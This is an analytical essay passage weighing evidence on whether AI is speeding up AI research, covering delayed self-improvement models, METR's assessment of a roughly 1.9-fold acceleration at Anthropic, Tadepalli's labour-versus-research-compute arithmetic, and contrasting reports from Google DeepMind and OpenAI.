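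Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result in a model based on the Jones equation. They assume that improvements help with research only after a fixed delay D, and prove that efficiency never becomes infinite in finite time, however large r is. When r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency is multiplied by about r during each delay. With r at 1.2 and a delay of 90 days, a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain about 11 months later, and a trillionfold gain 11 months after that.

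### A delayed loop can still accelerate

The time needed to train each new model therefore limits how fast an intelligence explosion could go and what shape it could take. Whether progress accelerates at all still depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

Ord considers it plausible that cycles would shorten for a while and then reach a minimum length. If each cycle doubles efficiency, efficiency grows about 17-fold a year with 90-day cycles and more than 4,000-fold with 30-day cycles. Growth would be faster than exponential while the company cut its cycles from 90 days to 30, then exponential at the higher rate until the AI approached some limit on what software can do. Ord thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would produce a decade of progress each year, could be dangerous.

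Delay also makes the strength of the loop harder to observe. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models recursive improvement with a lag, and finds that this affects how quickly acceleration or slowdown becomes visible. A loop could therefore be strong enough to accelerate for some time before the acceleration shows in model releases. Rising growth rates would not show where the process was heading, either. Ord calculates that if capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but has no singularity. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because it matters how quickly those times are falling and how much further they can fall.

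## Has AI research sped up because of AI or because of more compute?

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside the companies, because a better model's effect on research reaches public releases only after a delay. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR's staff worked on from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists their sources as about fifteen interviews with employees and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

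METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli replied that extra research compute caused much of the speed-up. The cause matters for a software intelligence explosion, because any speed-up that came from extra chips could not continue if the stock of chips were fixed.

### Twice the earlier pace

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

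The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that these models are dated by the day most employees could first use them, which puts them on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

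The choice of analysis makes a bigger difference. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

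AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own claim covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the scores reflect broader ability. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models already answer most questions correctly, so their scores have little room to rise.

### Training compute did not cause it

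METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If Anthropic had only been moving faster along an existing scaling curve, its training compute would have had to grow faster than before. METR's finding therefore suggests that the acceleration came from better methods and data, which fits Kaplan's later statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

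If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to supply the whole acceleration, so its growth must speed up by a larger factor than the total. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that efficiency would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. The Rosetta Stone study's figures give a similar result. Its total is 0.55 units a year, of which software supplies 0.3. Doubling that total with compute's contribution unchanged would require 0.85 units from software, or about 2.8 times as much.

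METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to. If METR is right about the cause, then, the acceleration came from people working with AI.

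METR saw no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers largely cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, notes that the reasons for crediting AI are also redacted.

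Outsiders can therefore only partly check the measured acceleration and can hardly check the 80 percent figure at all. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic ended that check before METR reached a conclusion.

In an earlier public risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found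 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much more productive are the researchers?

If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Research effort then grows as the square root of labour, so finding improvements two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. The faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement, perhaps to tenfold. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models.

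Such reports are weak evidence. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing, which he considered very unlikely. People who can now produce code many times faster may easily report that gain when asked how much their research has sped up.

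METR has since tried a better method. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This pilot is close to the trial that Cunningham and colleagues asked for, and its result can be compared with their threshold of about 15 percent more research effort per ECI point. Four points at 15 percent each compound to about 1.75-fold, so a 1.8-fold gain would meet the threshold only if the two models were about four points apart or closer. They would have to be closer still if experiments also matter, because a gain in labour would then raise total research effort by less. The pilot covers one small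 task with a clear score, and it compares two AI models, so it does not measure how productive researchers would be without AI.

### Tadepalli's arithmetic

Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out training compute but not research compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he splits the speed-up between labour and research compute using a formula from Greenblatt, labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55. If extra compute costs no more per unit than before, the company should also expand research compute K-fold, which multiplies the speed-up by K^0.45, for a total of K.

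On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55 percent of this gain and compute supplies 45 percent. Tadepalli applies the split to the 80 percent that METR credits to AI:

- AI: 0.55 × 80 = 44 percent
- extra research compute: 0.45 × 80 = 36 percent
- everything else: 20 percent

If METR's 80 percent applies to the 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With Tadepalli's 44 percent, the figure would be about 1.3.

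METR's interviews give this view some support. One researcher said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said that only ideas and compute now limited them, not code. Tadepalli also sees support in METR's expectation that there would be no serious shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, which he thinks is correct because Anthropic can buy more.

He also suggests, charitably, that METR may have reached 80 percent by crediting AI with the effects of extra research compute, because the compute would have been much less useful without AI. That is a reasonable way to explain what set off the acceleration, but it gives the wrong number for a company whose chips are fixed, which would get only the first factor, K^0.55.

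The choice also affects Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress has two requirements. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation must be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. On Tadepalli's figures, the second requirement is much harder to satisfy.

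### What if extra compute gets more expensive?

Tadepalli's split assumes that the price of compute stays the same however much Anthropic adds, which he admits is probably false. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. If so, Anthropic would add less compute, and more of the speedup would be due to AI.

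The table applies his formula to different prices. Its third column gives AI's share if AI and research compute together explain the whole acceleration. The last column keeps the 20 percent for other causes.

| Rise in the price of extra compute, per doubling | Research compute added when productivity doubles | AI's share, no other causes | AI's share, 20% from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% | 44% |
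| 1.5-fold | 40% | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 28% | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 23% | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 16% | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which matches the third column. That is a steep rise, but his own figure of 44 percent is the lowest in the table, and a moderate rise of 1.5-fold puts AI's share above half.

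These shares depend on labour and compute being fairly easy to substitute for each other. If they are complements, as the remarks from Anthropic's staff suggest, AI achieves less without extra compute, and the company has more reason to buy it. Tadepalli finds that AI's share then stays below 75 percent even if the price quadruples with each doubling.

Tadepalli considers two other ways the higher figure could be right. The first is that Anthropic was slow to move compute to research, but AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the company had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since dividing up compute is one of the main decisions an AI company makes. The second is that labour matters far more than the formula allows, with an exponent closer to 0.9 and compute's closer to 0.1. He finds this implausible because, by Epoch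 AI's estimates, companies spend more on research compute than on staff. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

### Did research compute grow faster than before?

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do. Neither he nor METR has published how much research compute Anthropic used before and after October 2025.

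Research compute was also growing during the earlier, slower period, so it can explain an acceleration only if it rose above its old trend. On Tadepalli's main figures, it would have to be about 1.7 times what the trend predicted. For example, if research compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow nearly sevenfold in the year to October 2026.

The public data don't show whether that happened. You estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but that average fits either steady growth or a recent jump, and it includes compute for customers. A jump is possible, because more revenue means more money for compute, and revenue has been growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024,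 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

If customers' money paid for an unusual rise in research compute, some of that rise would have happened even if AI had not helped Anthropic's researchers, so the charitable reading of METR's 80 percent would fail for that part. If research compute only followed its old trend, Tadepalli's 36 percent is instead due to AI or to the unexplained remainder.

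The two accounts also require different gains in productivity. Cotra's estimate of a four- to ninefold gain assumes that compute grew no faster than before. If research compute rose in step with productivity, as in Tadepalli's model, a gain of only two- to threefold would make discoveries two to three times as fast. A good measurement of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers would help to decide between the two accounts. The twelvefold gain that staff report, if accurate, favours METR's account.

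### Staying at twice the pace

A one-time rise in productivity can double the pace of research only temporarily. Faster progress uses up more of the remaining ideas each year, so research effort also has to grow faster to sustain that pace.

The Jones equation gives a rough estimate of how much AI would have to contribute to double the pace of progress. If r is 1, and research effort and efficiency both used to triple each year, then at twice the pace efficiency grows ninefold a year, and research effort eventually has to grow ninefold a year too. Hiring and chip purchases still supply a factor of three, so AI has to supply the other factor of three. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, and research compute on its old trend, AI would have to make researchers more than seven times as productive each year as they were the year before.

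AI only has to triple productivity each year if research compute also grows twelvefold a year, instead of its old trend of fourfold. A company might manage that compute growth for a year by moving chips from other uses, but it could hardly do so for several years.

One year of data at Anthropic is too little to show whether AI's contribution is growing this quickly. If the AECI keeps rising at its new rate through 2027 while research compute stays close to its old trend, that would be much stronger evidence of self-improvement than the acceleration so far.

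### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

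Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview a few weeks later. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements could both be true. As ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research effort just to keep its old pace, and AI may have supplied some of that effort. The index could then stay steady even if AI contributed a lot. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, though that is very little time. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, whereas an executive's remark about a "major factor" could mean almost any amount.

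Google DeepMind's steady index also suggests that Anthropic's 1.9 may not be typical of the industry. METR's 1.4 for all developers lies between the two. Anthropic may get more out of its models, may have started from a slower pace, or may have chosen benchmarks on which its recent models do especially well.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold over six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. The rise shows how quickly a company can adopt AI labour once it finds the models useful, but it measures effort, not progress or the value of the code. The share can't rise a hundredfold again, because it would reach 100 percent long before then.

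Tadepalli's formula does not account for coding models using chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI's total compute was growing during those months, so the company could expand its AI labour without necessarily cutting experiments, whereas one with a fixed stock of chips would have had to cut them.

### Research compute grew in every case

A developer knows how many operations each training run used, so it can use its records to separate training compute from other causes of progress. METR saw those numbers at Anthropic, which is why its conclusion about training compute is much firmer than its 80 percent figure. Separating the effects of AI labour and research compute is harder, because AI companies were expanding both throughout the period, and success with one gave them reasons to buy more of the other.

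A company could separate the effects of AI and compute with an experiment. It could give several research teams the newest model, let some expand their experiments freely, and limit the others to last year's compute, including the compute used to run the model. If the limited teams still found improvements much faster than they had a year earlier, AI could speed up research without more chips. METR's pilot already shows how to assign models at random, and the same design would work with compute budgets.

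Regulation might produce similar evidence. Tadepalli argues that if research compute explains much of the acceleration, governments have a stronger case for limiting that compute, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. Under such a limit, companies would keep improving their models and their use of AI while their research compute stayed fixed, and their rate of progress would show how much the extra chips had contributed to the acceleration.
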